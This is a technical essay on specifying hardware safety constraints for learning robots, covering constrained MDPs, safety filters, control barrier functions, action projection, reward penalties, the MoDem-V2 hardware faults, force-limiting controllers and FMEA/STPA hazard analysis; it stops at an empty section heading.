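# Setting Safety Constraints in Advance for Learning Robots with Unmodelled Hardware

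## What a learning robot is and which hardware limits it can break

A learning robot is a machine whose behaviour comes from training, not from an engineer's step-by-step instructions. Examples include arms that pick up objects, four-legged robots that climb stairs, and humanoids that jump. They are all built from ordinary electric motors, gears, batteries, and drive electronics that feed current to the motors, and each of these parts has limits. Motors overheat, gear teeth crack after enough load cycles, and a drive cuts its output when the current climbs too high. Exceeding a limit can cause a hardware fault, which is a stop or failure that the hardware or its low-level drive software triggers and a person usually has to clear.

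Designers write some of these limits into the training process or the control software before the robot is deployed. Other limits are not included in any simulator or equation, and some involve quantities that the robot's sensors don't measure. Which limits a robot is likely to break depends a good deal on how it learned its behaviour.

### How a robot learns its behaviour

The learned part of the robot is its policy, a function that turns what the robot senses into its next action. The inputs are typically joint angles, joint speeds and camera images, sometimes with a written instruction. The outputs are target joint positions or motor torques. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in robotics from analytical controllers, which engineers derive from equations, to policies that neural networks learn directly from data.

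One way to train a policy is imitation. A person demonstrates the task, usually by steering the robot, and the network learns to predict the demonstrated actions from the observations that preceded them. Many current imitation systems are vision-language-action models, which are large networks trained on images and text and then tuned on robot recordings. These recordings can be short. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of a chess-playing arm, used only 259 successful real moves, or about half an hour of motion. With 128 of those demonstrations, a policy first trained in simulation succeeded in 18 of 25 trials, while a policy without that training succeeded in 2. Half an hour of motion is evidently enough to teach a grasp, but it contains almost no information about wear that builds up over months.

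The other main way is reinforcement learning. The designer supplies a reward, a number that scores each step (forward speed minus energy used, for instance), and the training algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions that bring more total reward. This takes a lot of trial and error, including many falls, so most of it happens in simulation. Current simulators run thousands of copies of a robot in parallel on one graphics processor. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) reports training a four-legged walking policy in under 20 minutes on such a setup before transferring it to the real robot. To help the policy transfer, engineers use domain randomisation, which means varying friction, masses, delays and similar parameters during training so that the policy works across a range of conditions.

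Some policies keep learning after the transfer. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) recounts that reinforcement learning on physical robots dates back to the 1990s, but the early tasks were simple, with few possible states and actions. Learning on the robot keeps the simulator's errors out of the data, but exploratory actions then load real gears and motors.

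Simulators leave out many hardware limits. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that they commonly omit or simplify wear, material fatigue, thermal effects, and the behaviour of batteries, whose voltage depends on load, temperature and age. It also warns that a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. If a simulated motor never heats up, overloading it carries no penalty, so reinforcement learning does not train the policy to avoid it. Domain randomisation helps little here, because it can only vary parameters that the simulator already has.

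### How a constraint enters the mathematics

A constraint is a condition the robot must keep to while it does its task, such as a motor temperature below a threshold. The usual way to state one for a learning system is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task as a sequence of steps. At each step the system is in some state, the policy picks an action, a reward follows, and the next state depends only on the current state and action, possibly with some chance involved. The constrained version adds costs and a budget for each cost:

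maximise over π in Π:  E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to:  E[ Σₜ γᵗ cₖ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ Vₖ  for k = 1, …, K

Here π is the policy, and Π is the set of policies the designer is willing to consider. At time step t, sₜ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, aₜ is the action that π produces in that state, and the function r gives the reward. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later steps count for less, and Σₜ sums over all steps. E is the expected value, the average over everything that varies by chance. For each of the K constraints, numbered by k, cₖ is the cost incurred at a step and Vₖ is the budget, the largest expected total cost that the designer accepts.

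A budget on expected cost still allows some violations. Suppose the cost is 1 whenever the motor drive trips and 0 otherwise, a trip ends the run, γ is 1, and the budget is 0.05. A policy that trips the drive in one run out of twenty satisfies the constraint. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety and places budgets on expected cost at the lowest, where the method encourages the robot to respect a limit but doesn't guarantee that it will. The next level is probabilistic constraints, which must hold with at least a chosen probability, and the highest is hard constraints, which must hold at every step. Methods built on expected-cost budgets also typically allow temporary violations while the policy is still learning, as *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes.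 Such violations may be tolerable if they mean resetting a drive, but much less so if they mean a cracked gear.

For unknown hardware limits, the more basic problem is that someone has to supply the cost function cₖ. If nobody does, the policy can break the limit while satisfying every listed constraint. The cost also depends on the state sₜ, and a real robot's sensors measure only part of that state. A designer might therefore write a correct cost function for gear damage and still be unable to evaluate it on the running robot.

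In Brunke and colleagues' formulation, the robot's dynamics, task objective and constraints can each combine a part that engineers supply from prior knowledge with a part that an algorithm learns from data, so the constraints can be incomplete at the start. One way to complete a constraint is to use a limit model, a fitted or learned function that predicts how close the hardware is to a limit.

### Checking actions while the robot runs

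Training with costs shapes the policy beforehand, while a safety filter checks each action the policy proposes during operation and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. Cao and colleagues divide the usual design into a monitor, which computes a safety margin Δ(s, a) for the current state s and proposed action a; a simpler backup controller, which is meant to keep the robot safe; and a rule for switching between the policy and the backup controller. Under the common version of that rule, the robot executes the policy's action if Δ(s, a) is greater than a minimum Δmin, and the backup controller's action otherwise. The reason to add such a filter is that data-driven controllers often have few formal guarantees of their own, which is why Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, call for provable safety mechanisms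 at run time.

The monitor has to look ahead. A drone flying towards a wall too fast to stop has not crashed yet, but it is already unsafe. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) use this example in *The Safety Filter* to separate the failure set (states that count as failures) from the safe set (states from which the robot can still avoid failure indefinitely). Hardware limits can work the same way. A humanoid in mid-air may have a normal battery voltage but be about to make a landing that will draw more current than the battery can supply. Hsu and colleagues also stress that any guarantee holds only under stated operating conditions. In their framework, motor wear is one of the disturbances that a robust design has to bound in advance, and the guarantee no longer applies if the real wear exceeds that bound.

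To look ahead, a filter must predict the consequences of actions, and it can use a world model to do so. A world model is a learned model that compresses observations into an internal state and predicts how actions change that state. Hou and colleagues write this prediction as the probability p(xₜ₊₁, …, xₜ₊ₕ | xₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁, l), where x is the modelled state, a the actions, h the number of steps ahead, and l an instruction or goal. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes filters built on this compressed state, called the latent state. An encoder turns the robot's camera images and other measurements into a latent state, the filter uses that state to score the proposed action, and the backup takes control if the filter refuses the action. Such a filter can only distinguish situations that the encoder represents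 differently. This matters for hardware because most of the world models that Hou and colleagues survey predict video, which does not show the temperature inside a motor.

A control barrier function is a more explicit tool. It is a function h of the state that is positive in safe states and whose rate of decrease is restricted so that it never reaches zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define the safe set as all states with h ≥ 0 and require an action that satisfies

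dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes over time and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. In the simplest case α is a constant multiplier, so h may fall no faster than α times h. Take a joint that must not pass 90 degrees, on a robot whose actions set the joint's speed directly. Let h be 90 minus the current angle, and let α be 2 per second. At 80 degrees, h is 10 and the joint may approach the limit at up to 20 degrees per second. At 89 degrees it may approach at only 2. The permitted speed shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, so h stays at or above h(0)·e^(−2t), its starting value times a decaying exponential, which never becomes zero. If noise does push the joint past the limit, h turns negative and the same inequality forces it back up. When the policy proposes an action that violates the inequality, an optimiser can look for the permitted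 action closest to it, so the correction is as small as possible.

Ames and colleagues prove that the state stays in the safe set under regularity conditions on h and the controller. They assume the designer has h and equations for how the actions change the state. Both are easy to obtain for a joint angle. For gear fatigue, the designer would need an equation for how damage accumulates under load and an estimate of the damage already present.

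### Two questions that sort hardware limits

How hard a hardware limit is to handle depends a lot on whether it is modelled and whether it is sensed. A limit is unmodelled if neither the simulator nor the controller's equations contain it, and unsensed if no sensor that the robot has in operation measures the quantity that governs it. An unmodelled limit calls for analysis or data, while an unsensed limit calls for a new sensor or an estimate from other signals. The table gives one example for each combination.

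| | A sensor measures the quantity | No sensor measures the quantity |
|---|---|---|
| **The model contains the limit** | Joint angle | Winding temperature |
| **The model omits the limit** | Power limiter in the motor drive | Gear fatigue |

Joint angle is the easy case because an encoder on the joint measures it and the simulator's description of the robot includes the permitted range. According to *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), earlier training pipelines for humanoids represented actuator limits mainly through joint position limits and simple bounds on effort.

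Winding temperature is the temperature of the copper coil inside a motor. Engineers understand the physics of heating well enough to fit a model of it, but the coil often has no sensor of its own. The Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, shuts down when any motor passes about 86 °C. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) treats the robot's motor temperature readings as the lagged temperature of the stator and case together. The copper can be hotter than the reading during a burst of effort. A policy may also lack information that the robot collects. The policy in that paper, for example, receives no temperature input.

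The power limiter in a motor drive is the reverse case. Mechanical power is torque times rotational speed, P = τ·ω, and a robot can typically calculate it by estimating torque from motor current and measuring speed at the joint. But the training setup lacks the limiter's threshold and the behaviour of the electronics when the joint crosses it. Separate bounds on torque and speed do not guarantee that power stays below the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a joint may exert up to 100 newton-metres and turn at up to 20 radians per second, and that its drive cuts out at 1,000 watts. At 80 newton-metres and 15 radians per second, the joint is within both bounds but produces 1,200 watts. Power can also be negative, when a motor brakes a fast movement and energy flows back towards the battery. Wang and colleagues found that hard braking during flips and similar motions can trigger overcurrent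 protection on real robots, and they added a penalty on large negative power to the training of their Unitree G1 humanoid.

Gear fatigue is usually neither modelled nor measured. Aljalbout and colleagues include material fatigue among the effects that simulators do not typically capture, and a robot in ordinary service has no sensor that measures cracks in a gear tooth. The robot may behave normally until the damage is well advanced. In *MoDem-V2*, Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues (2023), who trained a robot arm directly on hardware, describe hardware constraints of this sort as "diverse, obscure, and unobservable".

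A limit can change its place in the table. The humanoid in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) drew so much current when jumping up that its supply voltage collapsed (a brownout). Its developers then added a battery model to the simulator and a penalty on voltage sag to the reward. In the model, all joints share one voltage, which sags under load and recovers with a delay. As the voltage sags, every motor has less torque and speed available. With these changes, no brownout occurred in any hardware trial. However, the developers tuned the model to logs from real jumps, so they could state the limit before deployment only after the robot had done some jumping.

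Often nobody has stated the limit. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists safety constraints among nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory, and notes that in many cases system operators and product managers assume such constraints without specifying them. This observation is based on the experience of three researchers at Google and DeepMind, not on a survey, and it predates most of the work on agile humanoids. Still, better algorithms do not remove the problem. The paper sensibly recommends judging a policy's safety by counting violations of each constraint separately, but this count includes only violations of constraints that somebody wrote down. Data may not reveal the missing constraints either. The three researchers expected violations to be very rare in a system's logs, and noted that a physical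 system likely has no observations of wear on its motors or joints.

A hardware limit can easily be treated as a preference instead of a constraint. The follow-up study *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm with constraints on its movement space and on joint velocity and acceleration. It lists wear and tear separately, as something operators would like to reduce alongside energy use. Treating wear as a preference is reasonable when each movement adds a tiny amount and a technician replaces the part on schedule, but not when a gear is close to breaking, because no amount of extra task reward makes up for the break.

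Whether designers can set hardware constraints in advance therefore depends on three questions. Can they anticipate a particular machine's limits before a policy accidentally exceeds them? If they cannot write a limit by hand, can they encode it as a fitted or learned model, even when no sensor measures the relevant quantity? And how could anyone verify that such a model covers the real machine, including how it will age?

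## Limits and penalties written by hand

Designers know some hardware limits before training. A manufacturer's data sheet gives each joint's range, top speed and maximum torque, and the designer can write these numbers into the software. There are several ways to do this, which differ in how much the designer has to know and what happens when that knowledge is wrong.

### Clamping commands

Clamping replaces any command outside the allowed range with the nearest end of the range:

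a_run = min(max(a, a_min), a_max)

Here a is the policy's command, a_run is the command the robot executes, and a_min and a_max are the limits. If a joint's top speed is 2 radians per second and the policy commands 3, the robot executes 2. The designer needs only two numbers per joint. However, a joint can move at a permitted speed and still be too close to its end stop to brake in time, so clamping each command separately does not enforce all the limits together.

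Jonas Kiemel and Torsten Kröger describe a refinement in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (2020). At each decision step, their software computes which accelerations will let the joint respect its limits on position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), both in the next interval and afterwards. The policy outputs a number u between −1 and 1, which the software maps onto that range:

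a = a_min + ((1 + u)/2)·(a_max − a_min)

If the safe range is currently −2 to 6 radians per second squared, an output of 0 gives an acceleration of 2 and an output of 1 gives 6. Every possible output corresponds to a permitted motion, so even an untrained network cannot command a forbidden one. According to the paper, unbounded jerk shortens the life of robot joints, so a hand-written jerk limit gives crude protection against wear. It limits one cause of wear but does not account for how worn the joint already is.

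This works because the software can check each joint's position and speed separately. It cannot check torque this way, because the torque one joint needs depends on the pose and motion of the others.

### Moving an action to the nearest allowed one

Projection handles all the joints at once. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, placed a small optimisation problem between the policy and the robot:

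minimise over x:  ½‖x − ã‖²

subject to:  Gx ≤ h and Ax = b

The vector ã is the action the policy proposes, x is the action the robot will run, and ‖x − ã‖ is the distance between them. The matrices G and A and the vectors h and b express the limits for the robot's current state. If ã satisfies every limit, the solver returns ã. Otherwise, it returns the closest action that does. In training, the layer added about 4 milliseconds to each step.

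Each limit has to become a row of this problem. Pham and colleagues defined an action as the change in each joint angle over one time step ΔT, so a top speed v_max becomes x ≤ ΔT·v_max. For torque limits, the software uses the arm's equations of motion, including the masses of its links, to express torque as a linear function of x. The team imposed 36 constraints on the joint positions, velocities and torques of a six-joint industrial arm, and 20 constraints against collisions. They generated the joint constraints automatically from the robot description files that manufacturers often publish.

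This problem would account for a power limiter in the motor drive only if somebody added a row for it. That row would have to be approximate, because torque and speed both depend on x, so their product, power, is not linear in x.

Projection worked for the limits the team listed. In simulation, policies trained with the projection layer never collided with anything. A policy trained without it learned to reach its target but not to avoid the obstacle, and on the real arm it knocked over a balloon in its way.

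The designer can also replace the equations with a fitted slope. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, assumed that a sensor measures some quantity c that must stay below a threshold C. They trained a small network g(s) to predict how strongly each component of the action changes c over one step, so that the next value is roughly c + g(s)ᵀa. If at most one constraint binds at a time, the nearest allowed action has an exact formula:

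a* = ã − λ·g(s),  with λ = max(0, (c + g(s)ᵀã − C) / (g(s)ᵀg(s)))

Suppose c is 0.8, C is 1, the policy proposes (2, 1) and g is (0.1, 0.2). The predicted next value is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2, which is 0.2 too high. Dividing 0.2 by gᵀg = 0.05 gives λ = 4, and the corrected action is (1.6, 0.2), which brings the prediction down to 1. The second component changes more because it has a larger effect on c.

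With this layer, Dalal and colleagues recorded no violations in ten training runs on each of four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay inside a region. To fit g, they first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending an episode whenever an action crossed the boundary. On a real machine, that data collection would be safe only if the threshold lay well below the point of damage. The method can make up for a missing equation, but it still needs a sensor to measure c.

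### Running a motion only if the robot can stop afterwards

A projection can fail when no allowed action exists, for example when the robot is already moving too fast to avoid an obstacle. *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2021) avoids such states by requiring a known way to stop. Every tenth of a second, a physics simulator runs the motion the policy proposes, followed by a braking manoeuvre that brings the robot to rest. If the simulation shows no collision and no excessive torque, the robot executes the proposed motion. Otherwise, it starts the braking manoeuvre that passed the check one step earlier. Because the robot begins at rest and executes a proposed motion only if it can safely brake afterwards, it has a safe option at every step.

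The designer must supply the position and shape of every obstacle, the torque limits, and a simulator that matches the arm. Kiemel and Kröger recommend measuring the arm's mass properties and subtracting a margin from the manufacturer's torque limits to allow for simulation error. In one simulated experiment, they cut an industrial arm's torque limits by 40 per cent. A policy trained without the torque check then exceeded them in 52.3 per cent of episodes. Adding the check reduced this to zero, while the average number of targets reached per episode fell only from 8.90 to 8.20. With two arms sharing a workspace, violations fell from 84.3 per cent of episodes to zero, but the average number of targets reached fell further, from 8.43 to 6.18. They also ran a trained network with both checks on a real arm.

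The guarantee assumes that a stopped robot is safe. This assumption is reasonable for collisions with fixed obstacles, but less so for some hardware limits. A motor holding a heavy load still draws current and keeps heating up, and a humanoid in mid-air cannot stop.

### Restricting actions to the constraint surface

Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, redefine the actions so that the policy can choose only safe ones. They write each limit as k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the robot's state, and add a slack variable μ, equal to the remaining room, so that k(s) + μ = 0. For a joint at 80 degrees with a limit of 90, k is −10 and μ is 10. All pairs of s and μ that satisfy the equation form a surface. A robot that starts on this surface and moves only along it never breaks the limit.

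The controller computes the motor command u_s, together with a virtual command u_μ for the slack, as

(u_s, u_μ) = −J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c + B·u

The policy's output is u, and B contains the directions that run along the surface. The quantity c = k(s) + μ is the deviation from the surface, ψ is the rate at which c would change without a command, J describes how commands change c, J⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, and λ is a positive constant. The first term cancels the drift ψ, the second returns the robot to the surface if it has left it, and the third applies the policy's output. The slack μ can change only slowly when it is small, so the robot slows down as it approaches a limit, much as it does under a control barrier function.

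To use the method, the designer needs differentiable constraint functions and equations for how commands move the robot. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the equations are wrong. In a simulated game of air hockey, they set the controller's value for the arm's top speed to between 50 and 150 per cent of the true value. Overstating the speed generally led to more violations than understating it, because the controller then issued commands that the arm could not follow, and lower-level software reduced them to the real limit. With the correct speed, violations occurred in 0.1 per cent of episodes, mainly because of the low control rate and tracking errors. The result suggests that when the model omits an actuator limit, the robot can also violate limits that the designer did write down.

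With a good model, the method allowed substantial learning on a real arm. A policy that scored in 87 per cent of simulated attempts scored in only 12 per cent on the real table. After 3,000 practice episodes over about 24 hours, it scored in 71 per cent, and the largest constraint violation in the evaluations stayed close to zero. Liu and colleagues give actuator wear as one reason robots should keep learning after deployment, but the constraints they list for the air hockey task concern only joint positions and where parts of the arm may go.

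### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

The last approach leaves the policy free to break the limit and makes doing so expensive:

r′ = r − w·v

A penalty lowers the original reward r according to v, which measures the violation at that step, and a weight w. The designer needs less knowledge for this than for any of the other approaches: no equations, only a way to measure the violation during training and a value for w.

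An effective penalty can be hard to find. Pham and colleagues trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target near an obstacle, with four different penalties for a collision. At 20 points, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, because it earned more reward by rushing to the target and sometimes crashing. At 1,000 points, it collided less but stayed near its starting pose and ignored further targets. It earned similar rewards at 100 and 200 points, but had half as many collisions at 200. Dalal and colleagues instead varied how far from the boundary the penalty began. None of the six distances they tried prevented violations, and the best distance differed from task to task with no clear trend.

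The timing of a penalty is a more fundamental problem than its size. A reinforcement learning policy learns that an action is penalized by trying it. Dalal and colleagues point out that the policy must break the constraint often enough for the penalty to spread through its value estimates. In a simulator, these violations use only computing time, but on hardware a real robot breaks the limit each time.

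### Hand-set regions in a 2026 system

Recent learning robots still use explicit limits. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) let AI coding agents run robot-learning experiments unattended on eight stations, each with two arms. The agents first write software that resets the scene, judges success and enforces safety boundaries, and they revise it in response to human feedback. They then try out training methods and improve the policy, but can no longer change that software.

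The boundaries restrict the arm's configurations and motion to a region large enough for the task. If the arm leaves the region, the attempt counts as a failure and the station resets itself. The agents write the code for these regions, so the limits are not strictly set by hand, but they are explicit and fixed before the policy starts to learn. With these limits, the agents developed policies that succeeded 99 per cent of the time on tasks such as sliding a T-shaped block to a target and inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes.

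A rule that ends the attempt acts only after the arm has crossed the boundary, so the region must leave a margin around anything breakable. The rule also protects only against damage that depends on where the arm is and how it moves, so a motor can still overheat while the arm stays inside the region.

### A robot that faulted despite its limits

MoDem-V2, a 2023 study by Lancaster and colleagues at Meta AI and the University of California San Diego, shows how hand-written limits can fail on a real robot. Robot learning and the models behind it have changed since then, but few papers describe this kind of failure so openly.

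The team used a Franka Panda, a widely used research arm, and three cameras. The arm had to push an object across a table, push a block up an incline, lift a juice container out of a bin, and turn a water bottle upright with a robotic hand. The robot started each task with ten demonstrations. People steered the arm to give the demonstrations for the two pushing tasks, and a hand-coded program produced them for the other two. The reward depended only on whether the task was complete.

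The team first tried MoDem, an earlier algorithm that had worked well in simulation. MoDem begins by training a policy to imitate the demonstrations. It then runs that policy with added noise and uses the recordings to train a world model and a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state and action. After this training, the robot plans each step by sampling many short action sequences, predicting their outcomes with the world model, and acting on the ones with the best scores.

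When planning began, MoDem sampled from the whole range of possible actions, but its world model and critic had been trained only on data close to the demonstrations, so their scores for unfamiliar actions were unreliable. The planner could therefore choose consecutive actions that were far apart. In the pushing tasks, an action is a target position for the gripper, so a large jump between targets can require a large torque. On the incline, the robot pressed so hard that it triggered a safety fault within its first two exploration episodes.

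This happened even though the team hard-coded limits on velocity, acceleration and torque in all their experiments. Lancaster and colleagues explain that tuning those limits did not solve the problem because a tight limit can stop the robot from exerting the force the task needs, while a loose one lets harmful actions through. On the incline, for example, the robot has to press against a block to move it uphill, and a torque limit that allows a firm push on the block also allows a firm push into the ramp. The acceptable risk may also differ between the start and end of an episode, or between early and late training, and a fixed limit cannot adjust to these changes.

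The team judged that MoDem would need too much human intervention to evaluate on the real arm, so there is little hardware evidence against it and most of the comparison comes from simulation. A simulated arm has no drive electronics that can fault, so the researchers counted a violation whenever the arm exceeded the manufacturer's torque limits or its gripper pressed with more than 100 newtons. They withheld this information from the policy. They already knew about both limits, whereas on the real arm any hardware fault counted as a violation.

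They also tested a torque penalty in simulation, with weights spanning three orders of magnitude. The penalty helped reduce torque later in training, but torque still spiked when the robot began to explore, and they had to stop training on the inclined push because of significant violations. On the bottle task, the penalty prevented the robot from learning at all. Overall, violations were very similar to those of MoDem without a penalty, as one would expect if the robot can learn from a penalty only after a violation has occurred.

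### Cautious exploration as a substitute for a stated limit

MoDem-V2 changes how the robot explores, in three steps.

The first change is to sample candidate actions from the learned policy instead of from the whole action space. That policy initially imitates the demonstrations, so at first the robot tries only variations on movements that have already worked. The world model and critic then mostly score actions similar to those in their training data.

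Next, the robot gradually hands control to the planner. At each step it uses the planner with probability α and otherwise takes an action from the imitation policy. The value of α rises steadily from 0 to 1, in most cases over 100,000 steps. At 12.5 steps per second, that takes about 2.2 hours. The real robot trained on roughly two hours of data or less per task, which implies that it was still taking some actions from the imitation policy when training ended.

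Finally, MoDem-V2 trains five critics instead of one and penalises plans on which they disagree:

score = mean of the five estimates − 10 × their standard deviation

Each estimate adds the reward that the world model predicts over the next five steps (0.4 seconds) to one critic's estimate of the reward after that. A familiar plan with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 4, while an untried plan with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 1, so the robot favours the familiar plan despite its lower mean. Separately trained critics tend to give similar estimates where they have plenty of data and different ones where they have little, so the spread of their estimates is a rough measure of how unfamiliar a plan is.

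In simulation, MoDem's violations rose sharply once exploration began, while MoDem-V2 generally had fewer throughout training and learned about as fast or faster. Most of the changes also reduced violations when added to MoDem separately, but on the bin-picking task, two of them, sampling from the policy and using the ensemble, each produced more violations than MoDem. The combination did much better on that task, so a change that sounds cautious does not always make a robot safer by itself. On the real arm, MoDem-V2 clearly outperformed its initial imitation policy and needed little human intervention.

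MoDem-V2 thus reduced violations without giving the learning algorithm the limits. This is an advantage when nobody knows them, although the hard-coded limits remained active underneath. But the method gives no guarantee, and it produces no limit that an engineer could inspect, test or transfer to another robot.

The score also leaves out hardware damage, because the five critics estimate task reward, which does not include torque, heat or wear. If all five predict that a forceful push will succeed, it gets a high score even if it strains the gears. Repeating the push makes this worse, because each success without an immediate fault makes the action more familiar. The robot's caution comes from staying near demonstrations that presumably did not trip the drive, but those ten short recordings contain little information about gradual wear.

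### Limiting force in the controller underneath

Several learning systems from 2025 and 2026 return to explicit limits but place them in a compliant controller beneath the policy. Such a controller makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected its tip to a reference point. The policy moves the reference point, and the arm follows. If something blocks the arm, the force on the obstacle grows as the spring stretches.

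In *Potential-Field Action Representation for Reinforcement Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), the policy can influence the arm only through this reference point, and the software limits the point's speed and its distance from the arm. The distance limit also limits the force. With an illustrative stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and maximum distance of 4 centimetres, the spring can pull with at most 20 newtons. The paper also derives a bound on the power that the moving reference can feed into the system, equal to the maximum distance times the stiffness times the maximum speed. At a maximum speed of 0.1 metres per second, this comes to 2 watts. A sudden jump in the policy's output, like those that caused trouble for MoDem, cannot push the force or power past these bounds.

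*Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) limits energy instead. The robot's stored energy must never rise faster than the power it exchanges with its surroundings, so that the robot cannot inject unlimited energy into whatever it touches.

Some tasks need a spring whose stiffness changes, for instance soft while the arm approaches a part and firm while it inserts the part. Changing the stiffness during a movement can make the arm unstable. *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar and Prakash, 2025) therefore lets the learning algorithm explore only stiffness schedules that satisfy a mathematical stability condition, and tests the approach on a real robot.

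A stable arm can still push too hard. *ContactRL* (2025), a study of robots that touch people's hands, argues that adjusting the stiffness does not formally guarantee a limit on force or kinetic energy. It adds a filter based on a control barrier function, and reports that forces stayed within consistent bounds across different objects, poses and participants without retuning. The arm was not especially precise, with an average error of between 1.7 and 4.2 centimetres, depending on the direction, in 30 real reaching trials.

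ENPIRE applies the same idea to its grippers. They close with limited torque instead of driving to a fixed width, so a misaligned attempt ends in a harmless stall. Xiao and colleagues consider this essential for robots that run unattended.

From the first step of training, these controllers guard against the sudden, excessive force that stopped MoDem on the incline. Somebody still has to choose the limits, and the old trade-off applies, since a 20-newton cap is useless for a task that needs 30. The caps also apply to each moment separately, while heat and fatigue build up over time. An arm that pushes with a permitted 20 newtons all afternoon can overheat a motor without exceeding its force limit. To write a limit that prevents this, the designer first has to find out what the motor can withstand, either by running tests, such as training an arm under a motor-current limit, or by learning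 from recorded failures.

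## Finding hardware limits before the robot runs

A designer can only test a motor against limits that somebody suspects it has. Safety engineers look for unsuspected limits on paper, using procedures that make them consider each element of a machine in turn. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the machine's parts, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that control it.

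### Listing how each part can fail

An FMEA team begins with a design description that names each part and its function. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, explain that the team then works upwards from the smallest parts, asking how each could fail, why, and what the failure would do to the whole system. For the knee of a four-legged robot, the table might begin like this:

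| Part | Function | Failure | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor winding | Produces torque | Insulation burns | Long, hard effort | Leg goes limp |
| Gearbox | Passes torque to the leg | Tooth breaks | Repeated hard landings | Leg collapses |
| Encoder | Measures the angle | Reading slips | Loose mounting | Foot lands in the wrong place |
| Motor drive | Feeds the motor | No output | Burnt-out transistor | Leg goes limp |

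The team scores each row for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores into a risk priority number. On ten-point scales, a broken gear tooth with scores of 8, 3 and 8 gets 192. Stiff grease with scores of 3, 8 and 8 also gets 192, although only the broken tooth makes the robot fall. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, consider the multiplication invalid because the scores are ranks, not quantities. The causes are more useful than the scores for setting constraints, because they suggest limits such as a maximum winding temperature or landing load.

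The table covers only the parts and failures the team thought of. A drive that cuts its output at high current is working as its manufacturer intended, so a team that lists failures can easily leave it out. Sulaman and colleagues also note that FMEA considers only one cause at a time. It can therefore miss a case where four knees together draw more current than the battery can supply, because no single part has failed.

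### Asking when each command is unsafe

STPA treats accidents as control problems, which can arise even when every part works. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could cause them. They then draw a diagram of every controller, the commands it sends and the feedback it receives. At the knee, the policy sends a torque command to the drive and receives the joint's angle, speed and current. The analysts go through four ways in which that command could be unsafe:

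| How the command is unsafe | Example at the knee |
|---|---|
| Missing | No braking torque as the joint nears its end stop |
| Given in the wrong situation | Full torque while the other legs already draw most of the battery's current |
| Too early or too late | The leg stiffens after the foot has landed |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The robot holds a crouch until the winding overheats |

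Each entry yields a constraint, such as that the policy must reduce knee torque when the total current approaches the battery's limit. The analysts can also draw the drive's current limiter as a controller whose command is to cut the current. That command is unsafe while the robot is standing on the leg, even if no part has failed.

Software can make sure that the analysts skip no entry in such a table. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model carries out the STPA. The tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. A policy that commands twelve joints would get 48 slots. But if nobody has drawn the current limiters, they get no slots, and a filled slot may describe one dangerous situation and omit another.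 With models from five vendors, the tool found between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system, though some of that spread presumably reflects differences between the systems.

A learned policy makes the analysis harder. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) point out that STPA assumes analysts can isolate individual control actions and their contexts, whereas a neural network spreads its decision-making over all its parameters. They therefore split the task into phases, such as take-off, obstacle avoidance and landing, and test the trained policy in each phase under disturbances, including sensor noise, wind of up to 40 miles per hour and actuators that respond up to five time steps late. The tests produce a range of conditions in which the policy worked and suggestions for retraining. The method, demonstrated on a simulated drone, gives no formal guarantee. It can uncover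 unexpected reactions to the listed disturbances, but these do not include battery sag or motor heat, so the tests would not reveal a limit that depends on either.

### How many hazards such analyses miss

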